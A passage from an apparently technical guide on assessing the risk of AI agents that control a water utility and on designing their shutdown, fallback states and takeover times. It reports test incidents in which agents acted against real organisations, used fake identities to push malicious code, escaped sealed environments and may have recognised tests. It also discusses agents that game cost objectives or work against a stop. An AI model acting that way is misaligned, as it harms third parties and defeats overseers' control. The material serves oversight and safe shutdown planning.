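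Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model against real systems or accounted for correlation between the factors in the numerator. The method handles one path at a time and does not yet cover several agents with overlapping controls. They did not test it on infrastructure.

A utility would need a much longer horizon. A robot can hit someone in 0.75 seconds, but the utility's storage lasts four hours at average demand. If the horizon is too short, a safeguard that only delays harm can appear to prevent it. A second reservoir that held another four hours' supply would have a high K over six hours but a very low K over two days. The paper also adds a penalty for time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe. The penalty was negligible over 0.75 seconds but became the largest part of the score in simulations of a hospital system over 12 hours. An undetected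 chlorine problem at a utility would be more like the hospital case.

### What test records can supply

All these methods need an estimate of how often an agent does something harmful, and records of AI tests are one possible source. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

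Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The interval allows for chance in a small sample, but it wrongly assumes that every run had the same probability of misbehaviour and that no run affected another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Some runs also affected later ones, because agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

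Even a more precise rate would not apply to a utility. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the safety classifiers. The task was offensive, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible within the rules. These conditions probably make the rate too high for a pump-scheduling agent, but nobody knows by how much. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

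The units don't match either, because a test run ends when the challenge does, while the utility's agent works continuously. If the utility counted each day's timetable as one run, it would expect 30 unsanctioned actions a year, but AISI's tests provide no basis for treating a day's timetable as equivalent to a run.

Rates also depend on what investigators count. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times higher, but AISI gave its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions. Anthropic counted cases in which a model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into a real organisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause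 investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across several companies, but a rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of runs.

Test records show which behaviours are possible and so belong on a threat list. They can also help compare models under the same conditions and show how quickly people notice a problem. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. The security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. For a utility with four hours of storage, the three-day delay in noticing would matter far more than the quick response.

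The utility's own logs are a better source for the frequency of harmful commands. If the station controllers record every command they reject, engineers can count how often the agent would have caused harm without the limits. These near misses should be more common than accidents, so even one year's count would be some evidence for or against the assumed rate of 0.5 harmful commands a year.

### Rare but very large losses

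Average annual losses don't show how bad a single failure could be. A failure that costs €1 million every ten years and one that costs €1 billion every 10,000 years both average €100,000 a year. A utility could set money aside for the first, but the second could bankrupt it.

Analysts sometimes report a high percentile as well as an average, as Karim and colleagues did, but this doesn't help with very rare events. If a disaster has a probability of 0.0005 a year, there is no loss in 99.95 per cent of years, so the 95th and 99th percentiles are both zero. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases, also understates the disaster. Only one in 100 of the worst 5 per cent of years contains it, so the average loss across those years is only 1 per cent of the disaster's full loss. It is therefore better to report the full consequence separately. For the utility, the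 analyst would write that 200,000 people could lose their water after four hours at average demand.

The utility also cannot confirm a figure such as 0.0005 by waiting, because it might see no event for centuries even if the true risk were several times higher. But it can check whether the layers behind the figure are independent.

### Correlated failure across sites

Many utilities may use agents built on the same model. If ten such utilities each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, there will be one failure every two years on average, whether or not the failures are related. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion if the failures are independent, but one in 20 if a shared flaw always makes them fail together. Utilities that expect to borrow tankers, crews or chlorine from their neighbours would then be unable to, because the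 neighbours would need them too.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same input at the same time, and that their agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable. Using models from different companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same company, and among larger models.

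More capable models may make the problem worse. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Using smaller models may not solve the problem either, because developers often train them on the output of larger ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that smaller models can inherit exploitable defects this way.

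None of these studies involved infrastructure, and correlated forecasts do not prove that ten pump-scheduling agents would fail on the same night. Each agent has different pumps, notes and demand. Something would have to trigger the shared flaw at many sites at once, such as a vendor's update or an error in a weather service the sites all use. Analysts can look for such common triggers even if they can't estimate the correlation.

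Correlated failures also matter within one utility, because the owner may want a second language model to check the first. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, an old experiment by Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial common failure. A second model should therefore not get full credit as an independent layer in LOPA. Comparing repair records with the pumps' running signals would be a more independent check because it needs no language model.

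### When a model update voids the estimate

An estimate based on one model may be wrong for the next. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems but kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this but reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

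An operator can't rely on newer models behaving better, even though the newest one behaved best. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in tests. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models detected the tests. If they did, the improvement might disappear in normal operation.

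AISI admits making this kind of mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. To avoid this, the utility can record the model version beside every estimate. After a model update, it should discard the estimated frequency of harmful commands and the credit for any layer that relies on the agent. Estimates for the hand controls, the storage and any limits the agent can't change would remain valid.

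### Whether to rank by consequence alone

When nobody knows how likely a failure is, analysts can rank threats by severity alone, which is roughly how Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) works. The main argument for this approach is that a made-up likelihood can hide a disaster. If an analyst multiplies the severity of losing a city's water supply by an invented probability of one in a million, that threat drops to the bottom of the list. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to where an intruder will attack, because an intruder can deliberately choose the weakest point.

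Cox argues that nobody can assign severity categories objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A faulty timetable, for example, might cause low pressure for an hour or leave the town without water for days. If the analyst always assumes the worst, they will rate most of the utility's threats as catastrophic, and the ranking will no longer help to choose between them.

Ranking by consequence also doesn't reflect safeguards that make a disaster less likely but no less severe. In the LOPA example, restoring the independence of the limits and alarms would cut the frequency by a factor of 100 without changing the threat's rank. Needless stops would probably rank too low, since each one may do little harm even if they are frequent.

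A reasonable compromise is to choose which events to analyse by their consequences, and then compare safeguards by likelihood. The comparison often works even if the starting frequency is unknown. If the utility's agent gave five harmful commands a year instead of 0.5, there would be 0.005 events a year with independent limits and alarms and 0.5 without them, which is still a factor of 100. The utility can therefore decide to revoke the leftover permission without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

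The utility needs to know the frequency of harmful commands to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Without a good estimate, it can use a range. If takeover is the only layer of protection, a range of 0.05 to 5 harmful commands a year gives between one harmful event in 200 years and one every two years. If the utility could not accept the higher rate, it should plan for that rate until it has evidence for a lower one.

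## Choosing the state in which to leave the infrastructure

Whether or not the utility's agent ever gives a harmful command, someone will eventually have to stop it, if only to replace the model. Before then, the utility has to decide what the pumps and dosing equipment should do once the agent has stopped. Switching off is right for some machines, but switching off every pump would be a poor choice of safe state here because the town would have water for only four hours.

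Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it moves to a safe state by itself when part of it fails. In a lift, for example, springs press the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so a power cut stops the lift. A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job after a failure, usually because spare equipment takes over. An airliner's flight controls have to work this way because pilots can't switch them off for repair during a flight.

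The third term, *minimal risk condition*, comes from driverless cars. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses it for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped on the hard shoulder is safer than one in a live lane but still at some risk.

A fail-safe design is possible only if the system has a safe state that it can reach and hold unaided. If it has none, something must keep running, and the owner has to pay for a fail-operational design or accept the risk.

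### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describe them in similar terms:

- **Category 0:** cut the power at once. The machine comes to rest however it can.
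- **Category 1:** bring the machine to rest under control, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to rest under control and leave the power on.

The right stop category depends on what the machine uses power for. A bench drill is harmless without power. A heavy drum may stop sooner if its motor brakes it before the power is cut, and a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet would drop its load if someone cut the power. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a motor can start again. According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, engineers may use category 2 only to change a machine's operating mode, not to shut the machine down when there is danger.

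The standard deals with motors, but its categories roughly apply to agents. Revoking every credential at once resembles category 0, and revoking them after the agent has handed over its work resembles category 1. Pausing the agent while leaving its credentials in place resembles category 2. The restriction seems sensible there too, since a paused agent can resume.

A motor without power eventually stops turning, but the pumps keep following the last timetable the agent sent, even after the agent stops. The utility must therefore decide separately how to stop the agent and what state to put the pumps in.

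### Machines and process plants

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, uses the escalator as the simplest case. Even an escalator, which is about as safe to stop as public equipment gets, can throw riders off their feet if it halts suddenly. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), and kept the immediate stop for emergencies.

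A process plant is harder to stop. Perez explains that a refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to that may cause the runaway reaction or toxic release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. An automatic system of sensors, logic and valves backs them up by bringing the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold.

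In many plants, a loss of power or signal also drives the process towards that state. The relevant standard does not require this, so an engineer has to check each item of equipment. A fuel valve should usually close when it loses power, while a valve that supplies cooling water should usually open, so "everything off" does not describe a single state of such a plant.

A nuclear reactor is the extreme case. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive products in the fuel go on decaying and giving off heat. A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, estimates that heat as:

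P(t) = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, T is how long it had run and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. For a reactor that had run at 3,000 MW for a year, the formula gives these values:

| Time since shutdown | Remaining heat |
|---|---|
| 1 second | About 180 MW |
| 1 hour | About 30 MW |
| 1 day | About 13 MW |
| 1 week | About 7 MW |

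A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and 30 megawatts of that heat can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. A reactor's safe state is therefore "shut down and cooled", and the cooling has to survive failures elsewhere. In March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down as designed when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed disabled the power supply for their cooling, and all three cores melted.

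Intruders may also attack the equipment that performs the shutdown. In 2017, investigators found malware, later called Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez recounts that it was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The controllers' fail-safe behaviour prevented something worse. Like the utility's chlorine limits, such controllers should be beyond the agent's reach.

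### Railways and other networks

A train that stops unexpectedly may be hit by the train behind it. Signals normally let only one train at a time into each stretch of line, but after a breakdown they may not warn the next driver. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail that went off under the wheels of an approaching train. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

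The default on that railway was to stop when communication was lost. The same default would be a mistake at the utility. If the station controllers switched off their pumps whenever they lost contact with the agent, a broken network cable could empty the reservoirs. The controllers should instead keep operating the pumps in some simpler way.

Railways don't always stop a train when a passenger raises the alarm. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This works only if passengers learn that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, noticed no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track.

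A stopped train can also depend on a running engine to stay in place. In July 2013, a crew parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurised. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

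With enough hand brakes applied, shutting off the engine would have done no harm. The firefighters dealt correctly with the fire, but nobody had made sure the parked train would stay put without the engine.

### Driverless cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

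Stopping to wait for an answer is a cautious choice for a single car, but it blocked streets when many Waymo robotaxis did it during San Francisco's December power outage. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 cars manually. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

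Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. Railways face the same problem, but they have signalmen to manage it. The company eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb was in a better state than one stopped at a junction, but it had to keep driving for a while to get there.

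How much harm the robotaxis did is uncertain. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, which is plausible but also in the company's interest. The stoppage count isn't a measure of harm, because it doesn't show which cars were blocking anyone. The mayor's text is better evidence, but it covers only one case.

The fallback also depended on people who could not answer fast enough. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, who wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The utility should check for the same weakness, because if all 14 stations needed instructions from one night operator at the same time, most would have to wait.

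### Services that must continue

An electricity grid has very little time to wait for anyone. Generators must supply as much power as customers and losses consume at every moment, because the wires store almost none. Any difference comes out of, or goes into, the energy of the spinning generators, and the grid's frequency falls or rises with their speed. Just after a sudden imbalance, the rate of change is:

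df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

In this equation f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is generation minus consumption, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that capacity. Suppose 10,000 MW of generators run at 50 Hz, with H equal to 5 seconds, and 500 MW of supply suddenly disappears. The frequency falls by 0.25 Hz a second. Without any response, it would take about four seconds to reach 49 Hz, the level at which grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically.

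The safe state for an agent that dispatches generators has to be continued operation. Automatic controls at the power stations can correct small imbalances in the first seconds, but a person or simpler program must soon send new instructions. An agent that only recommends tomorrow's maintenance outages can stop without automatic controls or a replacement.

Losing demand also upsets the balance. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in the eastern United States caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that many data centres count such dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, most of it on the third dip, and much of it stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect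 it manually.

Each data centre had protected its computers as intended. This left the grid with surplus power, which raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz. It also raised the voltage, which operators had to bring down. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage rose far enough to endanger reliability, so the event was a near miss.

A larger one followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, data centres in Virginia dropped 2,970 MW after a line failed. The loss raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In all, about 3,800 MW left the grid, the largest such loss PJM had experienced. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) thinks the likely cause is how the data centres respond to voltage dips. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

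In both events, one fault triggered the same protective action at many sites. On a smaller scale, the utility's 14 stations might send a pressure surge through the mains if they all switched to their fallback and started their pumps at the same moment. NERC similarly warns about reconnecting large loads to a grid in an uncontrolled way. Staggering the stations' start times by a few minutes would avoid the surge.

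Customers need water continuously, as they do electricity, but stored water gives the operator hours to respond instead of seconds. If pressure in the mains falls too far, dirty water from the surrounding soil can enter through leaks, so the supply may become unsafe before the taps run dry. The utility therefore can't plan to use all of its stored water.

### Why the previous version may not be safe

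Staff who need a safe state quickly may go back to whatever was running before. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, tried this on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the last. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, which kept sending orders after filling the customer's request.

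While the system kept trading, staff tried to find the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function then became active on those servers too, which made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC does not say how much of the loss the attempted repair caused.

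Switching this system off would have been a good choice. It would have prevented further trades, although it would not have reversed those already made. The regulator criticised the firm for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The utility's equivalent of the old code is the pump schedule that its staff used before the agent was deployed. That schedule is at least a year old. If the utility has since replaced a pump or connected a new housing estate, the old pumping times could leave part of the town short of water. Engineers should revise the schedule before anyone relies on it.

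### A procedure for choosing

The utility's staff can compare their options by listing every state they could leave the system in, including "off" and "as the agent left it", and answering three questions about each.

A threat model should give the number of hours or days that the infrastructure can remain in the chosen state, and the conditions that number assumes. Even stopped cars have such a limit. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, and some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

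Everything a state needs should be listed, including power, network connections, supplies and people, and each item should be checked separately. At Lac-Mégantic, the list would have included the locomotive engine that kept the parked train's air brakes charged. If a state needs the agent's account, the vendor's cloud or data that only the agent collects, it isn't available after the agent is stopped.

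**Whom could the chosen state harm?** The answer includes people outside the organisation, such as a fire crew stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. San Francisco officials complained that emergency services were having to move the cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo agreed there was too much reliance on those services.

The table applies these questions to the utility. It assumes that all the pumps together can deliver 3,200 m³ an hour, just enough for peak demand.

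| Candidate state | How long it can last | What it needs | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pumps off | At most 4 hours at average demand, 2.5 at peak | Full storage at the start | All 200,000 customers |
| All pumps on | 3 hours 20 minutes at average demand, if storage starts half full; then the reservoirs overflow | Power, and pumps that can run without a break | People near a flooded reservoir or burst main |
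| The agent's last timetable and dose | Until the end of the day | Both must be correct | All customers, if either was the reason for the stop |
| One operator runs every station by hand | Less than a shift | Practice, and working hand controls at all 14 stations | Customers, if the operator falls behind |
| Fixed pump schedules under local control | Seven days, then a review | A current schedule in every station controller, level switches, and staff for sampling and stock counts | Repair crews, if a pump starts unexpectedly |

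Fixed schedules under local control are the best of these options. Each station's controller stores a daily timetable that engineers wrote in advance. Under local control, it follows that timetable and rejects new times sent over the network, including any from a restarted copy of the agent. The utility will probably pay more for electricity because the schedule can't follow prices or demand as closely, but it can afford that for a week.

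The schedule alone is not enough. Suppose it delivers the usual 48,000 m³ a day and a heatwave raises demand by 10 per cent. The shortfall is 200 m³ an hour, so half-full storage would last 20 hours. On such days, level switches like the float switch described earlier start an extra pump. They can also stop pumps when a reservoir is nearly full. With these switches, the state can last as long as the pumps can keep up with demand. The seven-day limit is a judgement, based on the assumption that demand follows a weekly pattern and that weather and repairs will make the schedule less suitable after a week.

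The condition of the system at the start also matters. In the earlier example of the false repair records, storage was down to 2,000 m³ after 12 hours. If the utility then switched to a schedule that delivered 2,000 m³ an hour, the level would hold at average demand. But if the morning peak of 3,200 m³ an hour came next, the remaining water would last only 1 hour 40 minutes unless the switches started more pumps. The schedule should therefore specify a minimum storage level for entering it and what to do below that level, such as running every available pump until the reservoirs recover.

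Repair crews need protection that doesn't depend on any schedule. A fixed timetable doesn't account for current repairs, so it could start a pump while someone has it open. Before starting work, the crew should disconnect the pump's power at its own switch and padlock the switch. This would also protect them from the agent's mistakes.

Chlorine needs a separate decision because the last dose may be wrong. The simplest fallback is a fixed dose per cubic metre, which engineers set in the dosing controller so that the amount of chlorine rises and falls with the flow. This is suitable only while the quality of the incoming water stays much the same, so staff would have to take samples every few hours instead of once each morning. If badly dosed water is about to leave the treatment works, they should close the outlet and supply the town from storage for the few hours it takes to correct the water.

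The agent's purchasing can simply stop. A few days without new chemical orders would do no harm, as long as someone counts the stock on the first day.

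## Building the shutdown path

The utility has chosen fixed pump schedules under local control as its safe state and now needs a way to reach it. Many AI systems have no workable way to stop. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, most of those involving agents or physical harm lacked the technical means to carry one out. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentage is approximate.

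A complete shutdown path has ten steps:

1. A person or instrument outside the agent detects trouble.
2. A named person orders the stop, or a fixed rule triggers it.
3. The equipment stops accepting the agent's commands.
4. Staff revoke the agent's credentials.
5. They stop its sub-agents, its scheduled jobs and anything that would restart it.
6. They find the orders it has already sent, and keep, correct or cancel each one.
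7. The fallback takes control.
8. Instruments that don't depend on the agent confirm that the fallback is working.
9. Staff secure the records.
10. The agent restarts only if it meets conditions that the owner wrote in advance.

This order suits cases where the agent may be doing harm and the equipment can run for a few hours on the instructions it already has.

### Noticing trouble and ordering the stop

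The trigger can't depend on the agent's own reports, which may repeat its mistake. At the utility, level sensors in the reservoirs can feed a separate alarm panel. If every pump stopped at average demand, storage would fall by about 330 m³ in ten minutes, or 4 per cent of capacity, which is easy to detect. The timetable based on false repair records would be harder to catch, because storage would fall by only about 80 m³ in that time.

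The panel therefore also needs an alarm that sounds when the water falls to a set level, however slowly it gets there. If that level were 4,800 m³ and the tanks started full, the alarm would sound 6 hours and 24 minutes after the faulty timetable began. The operator in the earlier example took 12 hours to notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs fall below safety or performance limits.

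An operator doesn't need to know what caused a problem before ordering a stop. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The utility's operator should be able to stop the agent because the reservoirs are falling, and find out afterwards whether an intruder, a typing error or the agent caused it.

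The utility allows 15 minutes for the decision, which is too short to track down a manager at night. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK NCSC wants organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx adds, in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, that this person must be able to act "without a meeting". The simplest arrangement is to name the shift operator and write down when they must act, such as when storage is below the alarm level and still falling. A written rule also protects an operator who follows it and stops an agent that turns out to be healthy.

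### Cutting the agent off

In August 2026 the UK NCSC published a post on emergency controls and other safeguards, titled *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the post to 20 August and describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace.

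According to the post, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that to do this, they may have to restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its connection to the underlying model, in addition to stopping its process.

The utility needs both cuts. If it only closed its own link to the vendor's cloud, sub-agents there could no longer reach the pumps, but they could still email the chemical supplier. If the vendor only disconnected the model, no copy could make new plans, but commands already queued might still go out.

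Blocking commands at the equipment comes before both cuts because it works whichever copy or account sends the commands. The utility could put a switch between its office network and the station controllers that rejects every incoming command except those from the engineers' own workstation. The switch should still let outgoing data through, because unplugging the network cable would block the agent but also stop operators from seeing the reservoir levels and pumps.

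Revoking credentials is slower and less certain. A program that has already logged in may stay logged in after someone cancels its password. Turner reports two remedies from the UK NCSC's advice. Operators can give credentials the shortest practical lifetime, so even a copy of the agent that nobody has listed soon loses access. Alternatively, a separate program called a proxy can add the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it. Closing the proxy would then cut off every copy that relied on it.

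The advice also grades network access from level 1, where the agent can reach the whole internet, to level 4, where it has no outside access and the model runs locally. Heaton's summary describes level 2 as limiting the agent to an approved list of destinations. The utility could then isolate the agent by emptying that list, which is much quicker than finding every connection during an emergency.

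The vendor must disable the restart service before anyone shuts down the agent's main program. This may take longer than five minutes if the vendor has to find the right engineer, but by then the pumps no longer act on the agent's commands. Staff should also copy the agent's memory and the sub-agents' working notes before stopping the agent or any sub-agent, since a sub-agent's notes may disappear with it. Part of the ninth step, securing the records, therefore has to start earlier. The UK NCSC recommends keeping logs in storage that nobody can alter, where possible.

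### Handing over and restarting

Once the agent is isolated, staff review what it has already sent. At the utility, they review the pump times at 14 stations, the latest chlorine dose, open chemical orders and any repairs booked through the maintenance agent. They must check the repairs before the fallback takes control, so that nobody starts a pump that a crew has opened for repair.

They should overwrite the old pump times rather than delete them, because deleting them would stop the pumps until somebody loaded a new schedule.

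To confirm the handover, each crew reads the flow meter at its station and someone takes a chlorine sample by hand. A "local control" display only confirms that the controller changed its setting. The reservoir level is the best overall check, but it changes slowly, so staff should watch it for several hours.

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. One recent example of a careful return followed an American government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw AI models in June 2026. Perez describes how access came back in stages after the company trained a classifier to block a known way around its safeguards.

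Before restarting the agent, the utility could require engineers to correct the false records and the agent's notes, account for every sub-agent, and refill the reservoirs. If they can't find the original cause, they need a limit that would make a repeat harmless, such as a check of each repair record against the pump's running signal. The agent could then return in recommendation-only mode, with its old permissions restored one at a time. The UK NCSC suggests running experiments with autonomous agents in office hours before extending them to nights and weekends, and the same caution makes sense after a shutdown.

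### When to change the order

| Situation | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dispatches power stations | The fallback takes control before anyone blocks the agent | The grid can wait only seconds for new instructions |
| The agent only buys or trades | Block it and revoke its credentials at once | Every new order can add to the loss, and no physical process needs it |
| The agent has set a dangerous chlorine dose | Close the treatment works' outlet first | Blocking new commands leaves the wrong dose in place |
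| A healthy agent needs a new model | Hand over one station at a time, then revoke its credentials | There is time to check each station |
| The agent may be working against the stop | Make all the cuts together and send it no warning | A warning gives it time to start new jobs |

The table's last two rows conflict if staff don't know whether the agent is working properly. In that case, staff should block its commands first, because the pumps can follow the loaded timetable while someone checks the agent. That doesn't work for a power grid, where the fallback has to be running before staff begin to stop the agent.

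### Comparing takeover time with process safety time

A shutdown path works only if takeover time is shorter than process safety time. The utility allows 10 minutes for detection, 15 for the decision, 5 for isolation and 60 to get people to the stations, where someone has to switch each controller to local control:

takeover time = 10 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 90 minutes

The calculation assumes that all pumping stops at the start of those 90 minutes, so process safety time is the stored volume divided by demand. The pumps would often keep following the loaded timetable after the agent is stopped, but the agent might have mistakenly switched them off.

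| Storage at the start | Demand | Water lasts | Compared with 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 8,000 m³ | Average, 2,000 m³ an hour | 240 minutes | 150 minutes to spare |
| Full, 8,000 m³ | Peak, 3,200 m³ an hour | 150 minutes | 60 minutes to spare |
| Half full, 4,000 m³ | Average | 120 minutes | 30 minutes to spare |
| Half full, 4,000 m³ | Peak | 75 minutes | 15 minutes too short |

The path fails in the last row, so the utility doesn't have a safe shutdown path if the tanks can be half full at peak demand. To last 90 minutes at peak, the tanks must hold 3,200 m³/h × 1.5 h = 4,800 m³, or 60 per cent of capacity.

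Even that leaves no margin, because the crews would take over just as the usable water ran out. If a heatwave raised peak demand by 10 per cent, the tanks would need 5,280 m³. A margin of 30 minutes at normal peak demand would take 6,400 m³, or 80 per cent of capacity.

The utility can also shorten the takeover. The next table considers each change separately.

| Change | Takeover time | Storage needed at peak |
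|---|---|---|
| None | 90 minutes | 4,800 m³ (60%) |
| A fixed rule replaces the 15-minute decision | 75 minutes | 4,000 m³ (50%) |
| Crews set out when the alarm sounds | 70 minutes | 3,733 m³ (47%) |
| Controllers switch to their stored schedules when someone isolates the agent | 30 minutes | 1,600 m³ (20%) |

With the change in the second row, half-full tanks would still run out just as the crews took over. Sending the crews at the first alarm saves slightly more time because the decision and isolation take place while they travel. The only drawback is some wasted journeys. Automatic switching saves the most time, but it works only if every controller holds a current schedule. The utility should keep the higher storage requirement until it has tested every controller.

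### Keeping enough water in the tanks

The 60 per cent minimum may conflict with the agent's objective. Suppose the utility scores the agent on energy costs, and electricity is most expensive during the evening peak. The agent can save money by running few pumps then, letting the tanks drain, and refilling them at night. Lifting water into a fuller tank also takes slightly more energy. Keeping the tanks low could therefore give the agent its best score, but it would leave the least time for a takeover when demand is highest.

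A prompt telling the agent to keep the tanks above 60 per cent is not enough. Turner reports that the UK NCSC warns organisations not to rely on prompts alone, and also warns that an agent may lose important constraints during long tasks when its software compresses the *context window*, the text a model can take into account at one time. The utility's agent runs indefinitely, so this could happen many times a year.

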